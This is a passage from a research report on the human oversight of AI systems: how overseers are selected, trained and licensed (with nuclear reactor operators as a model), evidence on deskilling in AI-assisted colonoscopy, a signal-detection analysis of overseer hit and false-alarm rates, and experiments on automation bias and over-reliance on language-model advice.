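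Those figures describe who answers for AI at the top of a company. A chief executive may be responsible for a hiring program without seeing any of its scores. The same survey found that 27% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said employees reviewed all its output before use, but it did not establish who those employees were or why the company had chosen them. Respondents also answered before most companies had tried AI agents.

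GovCIO Media's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats* reports on a more recent survey of US federal chief data officers, in which 30% of respondents were also chief AI officers in 2025. The Data Foundation, a non-profit, ran the survey with the consultancy Deloitte, according to Deloitte's *The 2025 Federal CDO Survey* (2026). They sent it to 189 officials and only 12% replied, or about 23 people, so the 30% represents seven people at most. The result fits the other evidence on officials who hold two posts but adds little to it.

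Nobody appears to have surveyed a representative sample of organisations about who does the daily checking, what those people did before and how their employers selected them, so claims about the typical overseer are guesses. Even the federal figures cover only officers whose names could be found, and agencies that publish a name may differ from those that don't.

### What each ground for selection offers

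Gaube and colleagues say it is still an open question who is qualified to oversee AI. An employer can rarely use a single criterion to find someone with authority, skill and willingness to act, and the criteria emphasised differ across the four cases.

| Ground | Federal chief AI officers | Clinical safety officers | Waymo's remote assistants | Community Notes raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expertise | Knowledge of the agency, in most cases | Clinical registration and experience | Driving licence and clean record | None required |
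| Technical knowledge | Expected, but few have worked in AI | Risk management; nothing specific to AI | Taught after hiring | None required |
| Seniority | Minimum rank under the 2024 rules | Suitable experience | Required for complex events only | None required |
| Independence | Weak: the same officer promotes AI | Partial: answers to a professional regulator | Weak: works for Waymo or its contractor | Stronger: X does not employ them |
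| Measured ability | No test in the rules | No test of error detection in the standards | Certification for each type of request | Record of past ratings, for those who want to write notes |

A deployer may need both domain expertise and technical knowledge, but one person rarely has both. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* that an organisation can train people to detect AI failures even if they are not experts in the task. These people would still have to work closely with domain experts, and a small clinic may be unable to afford to employ both. Only experiments can show whether experts detect more errors than other people.

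Seniority mainly gives overseers authority. A chief information officer can insist that a department stop using a program, whereas a junior analyst who has found a fault in it may struggle to get a meeting. But senior people have little time, and rank does not make them better at judging AI. The undergraduate at the health department may have known more about recent models than some of his colleagues, though he would have needed strong backing to overrule them. Waymo uses seniority more narrowly. It assigns its most difficult events to its most experienced assistants, which makes sense when experience comes from doing the same job.

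Independence is harder to get from existing staff. A chief information officer who bought an AI system and promised that it would save money has a reason to overlook its faults. Chief AI officers face a similar conflict even if they hold no other post, because their job includes encouraging the use of AI. The emphasis on encouragement may have grown. Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, contrasts the Biden administration, which set up the chief AI officers' council to coordinate governance, with the Trump administration's focus on faster adoption. An officer who delays a project now has less reason to expect support from superiors. Frontier developers have the same problem when they appoint safety officers from their own staff.

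An outsider is not automatically safer. Ditz and colleagues examine how oversight can be attacked, and one of their extreme cases is an organisation that unknowingly hires a malicious overseer. Criminal checks like Waymo's may exclude someone with a record of fraud but will miss a person who has never been caught. Attackers might also bribe or threaten an honest overseer after she starts work. Good selection therefore helps with what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, but it cannot guarantee them. A second reviewer would offer some protection if the first were corrupt.

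### Could employers test candidates instead?

All these criteria are substitutes for knowing how well a person will do the job. Economists have tried to measure that directly for managers, and their methods could help in choosing overseers.

*How Do You Find a Good Manager?*, by Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024), addresses the difficulty of judging managers by their teams' results. A team may do well because its manager is good at managing or because the manager was lucky enough to get good workers. To separate these explanations, the researchers measured each person's skills individually, then randomly assigned each manager to several different teams. They compared what each team produced with what its members' own skills would predict. If a manager's teams repeatedly beat the prediction, the manager probably deserved the credit.

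The experiment also compared managers who got the job because they said they wanted it with managers chosen by lottery. Those who put themselves forward did worse on average, partly because they were overconfident, especially about their social skills. Better managers scored higher on fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems) and on a test of economic decision-making. Age, gender and ethnicity did not predict performance. The choice of manager mattered because a good manager had about twice as much effect on a team's output as a good worker.

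The managers in the experiment coordinated people, while an overseer has to notice when a system is wrong and interrupt it, so the result does not mean that organisations should choose overseers by lottery. Wanting to be in charge is also different from wanting to prevent harm, so the result should not count heavily against someone who volunteers to review an AI system. The finding on overconfidence probably applies better to overseers. An overseer who overrates her own judgment may override correct outputs, and choosing the most self-assured candidate could make this more likely.

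Testing managers this way requires many teams of people. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents* (2025), Weidmann, Xu and Deming tested whether AI agents could replace the human teams. Participants led groups of AI agents through a set of problems and also led several randomly assigned human teams. Their scores with the agents correlated at 0.81 with their measured effect on the human teams (1 would be perfect). Good leaders of both kinds of group asked more questions and took turns more in conversation. They also scored higher on tests of social intelligence, fluid intelligence and decision-making, but their level of education made no difference.

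The study used AI agents in place of human team members to predict how well someone would lead people. The score reflected how well the group solved its problems. It did not separately measure whether the leader would notice an agent that gave a confident wrong answer, or stop one that exceeded its instructions. The result therefore does not prove that good managers make good overseers of AI agents.

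The design is still promising. An employer could give candidates a set of AI outputs with known errors, then count both the errors they miss and the correct outputs they reject. The test would need realistic cases, and enough of them that one lucky catch would not decide the result. A hospital could use old scans with confirmed diagnoses. Waymo already trains its assistants on recordings of real events, so it could use these recordings for such a test and check whether scores at hiring predict mistakes on the job.

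Riedl and Weidmann studied a task closer to ordinary work with AI in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2025). They analysed data from 667 people who answered questions with and without a chatbot. Using a statistical model that accounted for each question's difficulty, they found that solving problems alone and solving them with AI were distinct abilities. People who were better at understanding another's perspective did better with the chatbot, but not when working alone.

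An employer that promotes its best analyst to work with an AI system may therefore be choosing the wrong person. This applies most directly to operators, since the people in the study were using a chatbot to get answers and had no duty to protect anyone else from its mistakes. Working smoothly with a chatbot might make a person slower to challenge it, but the study was not designed to test this. Before choosing overseers on this basis, a hospital would have to show that people who get more out of the software are also better at noticing when it is wrong.

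## How are oversight jobs designed and people trained for them?

A hospital can choose the right overseer and still give her a job that nobody could do well. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem among people who monitored automated industrial plants and aircraft, and much of what made their work difficult also applies to overseeing AI. Her central irony was that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more may depend on the person monitoring it. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the remaining tasks to that person.

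### What makes the job hard?

Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, but then somebody must notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without paying attention to them.

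The half-hour limit applies better to the safety driver in a self-driving test car than to a radiologist, who always has another scan to read. The radiologist's difficulty is finding the software's errors among a large number of correct results, when a wrong result may look just like a right one. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a control system can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to fix. A chatbot has the defect she warned about when it gives wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

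Overseers also lose skill through lack of practice. A plant operator who has spent months watching a machine do the work gets worse at doing it herself. When she has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual. She also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An on-call overseer who has to respond within seconds when a car needs help doesn't have time to do this.

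People keep this kind of knowledge by using it and finding out whether they were right. Overseers often get little feedback, as happened with the tutors on the statistics course.

Bainbridge thought that monitoring without the skill to take over was among the worst kinds of work, because it was very boring but carried a lot of responsibility. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

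### Experts overseeing an AI grader

The workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* show that people overseeing AI can have difficulty within minutes of starting. Twelve students and researchers, all with grading experience, worked in four groups of three to oversee an AI system that had graded university tests in programming or psychology. They were given the AI's marks and a sample solution, and had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

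The instructions required a person to check the AI's marks for errors, but most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They later agreed that this was inefficient and that they could never have finished. Bainbridge had described a similar result from a 1980 study, in which operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made every decision themselves and then also had to check the computer.

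On reflection, the participants preferred to check a selection of answers. Some proposed checking extreme cases, such as answers with full marks or none, where they expected the AI to be less reliable. Others wanted to focus on students the AI had narrowly failed. A few picked the answers that were easiest or most fun to read.

Participants' choice of which errors to look for affected how they felt. One looked for answers that had wrongly been given full marks and felt bad about taking points away from students. Another tried to help students who had been unfairly failed and had a better time. If employers let overseers choose their own cases, the overseers may drift towards the errors that are pleasant to correct.

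From these discussions, the researchers identified four needs:

- a clear understanding of the overseer's role, tasks and responsibilities
- insight into what the AI can do and how it reached its decisions
- a meaningful contribution to the work
- contact with other overseers, and some way of discussing decisions with the AI.

The researchers then compared these needs with SMART, a model from organisational psychology that describes five characteristics of good work. The table shows how each applies to the grading task.

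| Characteristic | Trouble in the workshops | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating: varied work that requires thought | Rechecking routine answers was boring and tiring | Bring ambiguous and borderline answers to the front |
| Mastery: knowing the task and how well one is doing it | People were unsure whether to grade or to oversee | Show the AI's confidence and the effect of each intervention |
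| Autonomous: control over timing and methods | People could choose a method but did not know what they were entitled to decide | Let overseers choose what to inspect, within a clearly defined role |
| Relational: contact with colleagues and those affected | People wanted to discuss odd answers and encourage students | Let overseers share cases and add comments for students |
| Tolerable: manageable demands that do not conflict | Some felt so responsible that they would have finished the grading at the weekend | Set smaller goals and remind people to stop or take a break |

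These changes can work against each other. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer because it tempted them to regrade everything. Some participants went further and wanted overseers to ask the AI to reassess an answer instead of correcting it themselves. That would make the role clearer but would also remove the power to override a mark, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act expects overseers of high-risk systems to have. A friendly AI "colleague" might make the work less lonely but the AI's mistakes harder to challenge.

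The participants drew their interfaces on paper, so it is unknown whether these designs would help anyone catch more errors. The study also covered only twelve people doing one short task, so it can't show what happens after six months. Its most useful warning is that experts may carry on doing their old work when an employer asks them to oversee it.

### How nuclear plants license reactor operators

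The job of reactor operator at American nuclear plants is an unusually complete example of a job designed around rare failures. Operators run the plant's controls alongside automatic control and protection systems and have to act when those systems malfunction, so they have much in common with overseers of AI.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each operator individually. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor Operator Licensing*, applicants need several years of related experience, followed by extensive training in the classroom, on a simulator and on the job. The company that runs the plant analyses the job, designs training around what an operator must learn, tests whether trainees have learned it and revises the training based on how operators perform at work. An accrediting board within an industry safety group reviews these programmes, and the NRC monitors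 the board.

According to the NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators*, an applicant must score at least 80% on a written test of 75 multiple-choice questions and pass an operating test, which includes a walk through the plant and a demonstration on its simulator. Senior operators, who supervise the others, answer another 25 questions and take a harder operating test. Plant companies draft about nine in ten of the exams, but the NRC must approve them, and its own examiners run every operating test.

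Someone who fails can apply again after two months, according to CustomsMobile's reproduction of the rule, *Re-applications*. Her employer must describe the extra training she has had and certify that she is ready. After a second failure, she must wait six months.

A licence covers only one plant and specified controls there. An operator at a power reactor must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, according to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. If she falls short, she must complete 40 hours under the direction of a licensed colleague before resuming her duties. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and the procedures for handing over a shift.

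Operators also have to requalify continuously. They take an operating test every year and a written exam in each training cycle of up to two years. The rules list 27 kinds of event and control action that operators must practise if they apply to their plant, 12 of them every year. These include losing electrical power, losing coolant and, most relevant to AI, a malfunction of an automatic control system. Operators can practise on a simulator if it closely resembles their plant.

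An operator who fails to requalify may need further training before she can return to work. Her licence expires after six years, or sooner if she leaves the job or the company decides she no longer needs it. To renew it, she must show that she has worked competently and safely, and the NRC considers any violations or reprimands on her record. The NRC can also modify or revoke a licence.

### What AI deployers copy and what they lack

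Some organisations that use AI have adopted parts of this system. Waymo comes closest among the cases described earlier.

| Part of the scheme | Reactor operators | Nearest equivalent for AI overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Several years of related experience and a medical examination | Waymo requires five years with a clean driving record, and drug checks; England's health service requires a registered clinician as safety officer |
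| Examination | Written exam and simulator test, with the regulator's approval | Waymo certifies assistants for each type of request |
| Limits on the role | One plant and specified controls | Waymo's software blocks tools for which an assistant has no certificate |
| Regular practice | Minimum number of shifts each quarter | The EU AI Act sets no minimum |
| Retesting | Operating test every year | The EU AI Act sets no schedule |
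| Loss of the role | Expiry, failure to requalify or revocation | A clinical safety officer can lose her professional registration |

The largest gap is in training and testing after someone gets the job. EU law will require deployers to give overseers of high-risk systems the necessary training, but it doesn't set how long that training remains valid. An overseer could pass a good test in her first week and never be tested again. Most of these arrangements also lack outside examination. A company that tests its own overseers has a reason to make the test easy, especially if it is short of staff. A regulator could follow the nuclear model by letting companies write most of the questions, but requiring its approval of them and watching candidates perform.

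Copying the whole scheme would be excessive for many uses of AI. A small employer won't put a recruiter through years of preparation so she can question interview scores. AI systems also change faster than reactors. If a licence covered only one version of a diagnostic program, the vendor might replace that version before a radiologist finished qualifying. Retesting overseers after a significant update would be easier to manage. The NRC's rules already require operators to keep up with changes to the plant's design.

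Some nuclear operators now come under lighter rules. A newer category in the eCFR, the "generally licensed reactor operator", lets a plant's own programme, rather than the NRC, set and run the exams, though the NRC must have the chance to attend the first one an operator takes. Trainees must still handle the controls of the plant or a simulator, and they must take requalification exams.

### What should the training contain?

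A lecture on automation bias is cheap and may be enough for an employer to meet the EU's weakened AI literacy duty, but Bainbridge gives reason to doubt that it would help much. She argued that people who learn about a process in a classroom, without practical exercises, understand little of it and soon forget it because they have no experience to connect it to.

Practice need not be expensive. Bainbridge thought that a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that people needed a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. The old scans suggested earlier for testing candidates might be enough for a radiologist to practise on. Someone who takes over a vehicle at speed needs much more realistic practice.

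Trainees should also see the system fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated plant with help from a fault-diagnosis program. Those who had experienced failures of the program during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although still not completely. Participants could check the advice against readings from the plant, but someone reviewing a long AI-written analysis may have nothing so convenient to check it against.

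A training course also has to include different kinds of failure. If trainees see only one kind of error, they may learn to recognise that error and miss the rest. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies for dealing with unfamiliar events. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

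Bainbridge concluded that systems that rarely fail may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice in their ordinary work. Employers may be reluctant to pay for this training, since it looks wasteful when failures are so rare.

### Does working with AI erode an overseer's skill?

*The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 opinion article from the World Economic Forum, argues that oversight grows weaker as AI improves. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI, for example, may lose the judgment she gained from drafting her own. The argument is plausible and close to Bainbridge's, but direct evidence is scarce. A 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one study that directly showed clinicians losing skill after exposure to AI.

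That study concerned colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. Software can mark suspicious growths on the screen, but the doctor still has to find whatever it misses, so her unaided skill matters even when the software is on.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. From then on, doctors alternated between working with and without it, depending on the examination date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the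 software.

Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using the software, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After they started using it, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be minor or very serious. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

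Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. But the doctors' workload also changed. After Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may simply have been rushing, but the researchers had no data on how long each bowel inspection took. The patients also differed somewhat between periods, although adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result.

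The study is harder to interpret because, in the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Perhaps their skill had declined so much that the software only partly made up for it. Busier clinics or different patients could also have reduced detection both with and without AI. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, likewise warned against blaming AI alone.

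A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

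| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant improvement was among inexperienced doctors while they were using AI. Once the AI was removed, their detection rate, adjusted for differences among patients and among doctors, was about the same as at the start. The software helped them find more polyps but did not clearly improve their ability to find them unaided.

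The trial has its own weaknesses. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors also took about two years to complete the study, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. The measure excludes small polyps, which are probably the easiest for an inattentive doctor to miss. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI did not decline, and an editorial called *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed it as reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues warn that this study too may have confused the effects of AI with those of time.

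The two main studies may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues measured performance after the AI was removed, but the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Reliance on the software might therefore make doctors less alert for a while without destroying their skill. This would be limited comfort for overseers, whose position is much more like that of the Polish doctors because their employers don't usually take the AI away.

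### Practice without the AI

Critics of the Polish study also disagreed about what a loss of unaided skill would mean. In a letter to the journal with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) preferred the term "skill reallocation". When software reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can give more attention to others, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They argued that this becomes unsafe if the hospital fails to preserve the skills people need when the software is absent or wrong.

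They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, because a good combined result could hide a doctor who can no longer work alone. They also recommend scheduling periods with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation, and say the software should show how uncertain each suggestion is and which part of the image led to it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real. They also suggested that "cognitive forcing" techniques, which make people think before they accept a suggestion, might help.

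Scheduled practice is an older idea than AI. Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. The World Economic Forum article compares such practice to pilots flying without autopilot and recommends that institutions require it, so that it doesn't depend on individuals' good intentions. The NRC's minimum number of shifts serves a similar purpose.

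If the AI helps doctors, switching it off on some days to keep them in practice may give the patients who come on those days a worse examination. A review of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points, although many studies of everyday practice have found no benefit. Simulation avoids this risk to patients and lets the hospital include errors it already knows about. But people may try harder in a simulation than on a busy afternoon, so the hospital would still need to check their ordinary work.

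The dilemma is greatest for trainees. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving AI to inexperienced doctors first, because they gained the most from it. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov want trainees to have regular sessions without AI so that they learn to search the bowel themselves. A hospital could do both, using the software to protect patients and setting aside supervised time for trainees to work without it. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

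## How well do overseers catch errors?

When an overseer checks an AI system's outputs, rejecting a wrong output is a hit and accepting a right one is a correct acceptance. Accepting a wrong output is a miss, and rejecting a right one is a false alarm. These terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to overseers, who have to pick out inaccurate or unfair outputs.

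Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 20 of them are wrong. The overseer catches 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the 980 correct ones.

| | Wrong outputs (20) | Right outputs (980) |
|---|---|---|
| She rejects | 12 hits | 49 false alarms |
| She accepts | 8 misses | 931 correct acceptances |

Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 AI outputs, of which 20 are wrong. She catches 12 of the errors but also flags 49 of the 980 correct outputs, a false alarm rate of 5%. She is therefore right in 12 of her 61 interventions, or about 20%. Most of her interventions are mistaken because there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, so a 5% false alarm rate produces more false alarms than there are errors to catch.

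If she corrects every error she catches but spoils every right output she rejects, she leaves 57 errors where the system alone would have left 20. Checking can still be worthwhile, because a false alarm may take a radiologist two minutes to recheck, while a hit may save a patient with a haemorrhage. At these rates, it is worthwhile if a hit does more than about four times as much good as a false alarm does harm, ignoring the overseer's wages. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), defines effective oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and counting interventions can't establish whether an overseer has that impact.

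### Skill and caution

Signal detection theory separates how good an overseer is at telling wrong outputs from right ones (her sensitivity, d′) from how much evidence she wants before she intervenes (her criterion, c). If H is her hit rate and F her false alarm rate, then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve. The overseer in the example has a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about 0.7. The positive c means that she is reluctant to intervene.

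Suppose her manager tells her to be more suspicious, and c falls to zero while her skill stays the same. She would catch about 17 of the 20 errors but also reject about 168 correct outputs, so only 9% of her interventions would be right. To catch more errors without raising more false alarms, she needs more skill or better information.

According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if evidence of an error reaches the overseer, she notices it, and she interprets it correctly. A hospital should find out which of these steps is failing before it spends money on a fix. Training won't help a radiologist if the warning never reaches her screen, and if she sees the warning but misreads it, making it brighter won't help.

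Her results also depend on how rare errors are. If the vendor improves the system until only 2 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, she catches about one error and raises about 50 false alarms, so about 2% of her interventions are right. If 200 were wrong, 75% would be right. Even the 2% figure assumes that she stays equally alert when almost nothing goes wrong, which Bainbridge's work on monitoring gives good reason to doubt.

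### Finding out the rates

An employer can calculate these rates only if it knows which outputs were wrong, and when errors are rare it has few cases to measure. If an overseer catches 12 of 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for her true hit rate runs from about 36% to 81%. An employer could plant extra errors to get a better estimate, but then errors would no longer be rare, and the overseer might check more carefully than usual. Langer, Lazar and Baum write in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that regulators face the same trade-off between checklists and testing that Laux described for companies.

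People may also disagree about what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a hiring system that selects 30% of female candidates and 40% of male candidates. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which may count as unfair under the provider's own standard. But with ten candidates of each sex, the difference is one person. It is unclear whether the deployer's overseer has to accept the provider's definition of fairness, so it is also unclear whether an overseer who lets the output through has missed an error.

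A further difficulty is that text from a language model can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. A summary with nine accurate sentences and one invented sentence is hard to classify as right or wrong.

### Professionals judging job and loan applicants

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on whether people correct a biased system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The experiment took place in 2023 and used an older kind of prediction model, so it is now historical evidence.

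The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train "generic" models, which took gender and nationality into account, and "fair" models, which did not. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

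Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with recommendations from one of the models. The researchers told those who had a model which kind it was, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done at the sums or how much that applicant had repaid.

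Participants without AI favoured women and Germans on average. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women, and the AI's influence also disadvantaged Italians. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one.

Participants did not follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendations. The generic AI reversed the direction of gender discrimination even though participants often ignored it, so an employer could not have relied on their independence to protect applicants.

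Thirteen participants joined follow-up interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They thought they were better than the AI at judging an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities, and doubted that it could grade an interview. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they rarely learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well.

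EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim, but the participants were operators who were paid more for picking good performers, and nobody had assigned them to prevent discrimination. People with a clear duty to look for bias might have done better.

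### Following the advice one already agrees with

Automation bias would lead an overseer to accept too many recommendations of every kind. In a study of public-sector decisions, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) also examined "selective adherence", which means following an algorithm's advice when it fits what one already believes. Gaudeul and colleagues cite this work among several studies of selective adherence, and warn that a biased recommendation can strengthen a prejudice by making it look objective.

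An overseer who behaves this way will catch more of the system's errors when its biases differ from hers than when they match. If both she and the system underrate older applicants, she will see nothing to correct, though her overall hit rate might still look respectable.

The Joint Research Centre experiment gives this idea only partial support. According to its conclusion, people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the generic AI more when it agreed with them. But in the analysis, personal preferences affected choices about equally whether people had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI.

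HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a later experiment at the University of Washington in which people were more willing to go along with a biased system. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated AI suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Four of the candidates had equal credentials, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants' choices mirrored the bias in the suggestions.

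### Do people and AI do better together?

Hundreds of experiments have compared people working with AI to people or AI working alone. They show whether human involvement improves the final result, though they don't usually count the errors people catch. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as an overseer does when approving outputs.

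That analysis is now historical because it covered mostly older AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated it for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. The figures below are in Hedges' g, which expresses differences in standard deviations so researchers can compare results measured in different units.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
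|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| Person with AI, compared with whichever is better alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

In both periods, AI helped people, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The second finding is less certain for generative AI, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

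Averages also hide large differences between tasks. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with earlier experiments that used the same design for different tasks.

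| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

One proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust themselves. That seems plausible for identifying birds. Someone who knows what a heron looks like can dismiss a wrong label at once, while someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the software. This is a problem for oversight because organisations have most reason to buy a system when it outperforms their staff, who would then be less able to tell when it is wrong.

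### When a language model makes the mistake

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that, across 736 answers from 46 doctors, accuracy rose from 70.8% without a language model to 82.6% with one. The study also looked at what happened when a doctor and the model disagreed, and whether the doctors thought at least one of the model's cited sources supported its answer.

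| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor was wrong and took the model's correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Doctor was right and resisted the model's wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

Doctors trusted both good and bad advice more when its citations seemed to support it. The second row matters most for overseers, because doctors who knew the right answer gave it up about two times in three when the model's wrong advice seemed to have a source behind it. The figures don't prove that adding a citation causes the whole change, because the doctors themselves rated whether the citations supported the advice, and some may have rated a source more generously because they already found the answer convincing.

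*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports a similar problem among people who evaluated text from language models. Fluent writing and citations could hide factual errors from them, and checking everything was a heavy burden.

How people use an AI system also seems to affect whether they catch its errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 77 people answered quiz questions, summarised articles and planned trips using a language model that the researchers had seeded with plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it less made sure they understood the task and looked closely at particular details. Those who relied on it too much often skipped checking that they understood the task, pasted in whole paragraphs and kept going back to the model. Some people hesitated over the misinformation but accepted it anyway.

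A recommendation can also change how much evidence a person demands. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) describes an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no help. Others received a recommendation from GPT-4, released in 2023, either alone, with an explanation or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A further group had the tools but no recommendation. The researchers selected the AI's outputs so that 70% were correct.

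Overall accuracy was about the same in every group, but people who received any recommendation needed less evidence before they said a theme was present. The shift was largest among those who also got an explanation. People given tools but no recommendation needed about as much evidence as people working unaided, though they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those given only a recommendation. An employer who looked only at accuracy would not notice that recommendations had lowered people's standard of evidence, which would mean more false accusations if the task were matching suspects to evidence.

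The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the effect may not be the same size in police work. An AI that is wrong 30% of the time also gives people many more reminders to check its answers than a good commercial product would.

### What makes people better or worse at it?

Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present, but lowered their standard of evidence as much as everyone else. They describe this as experts being just as susceptible as novices, although their "experts" were laypeople with more relevant knowledge. The physician study, which tested real professionals, also suggests that an overseer with expertise is more likely to know the right answer but may still abandon it.

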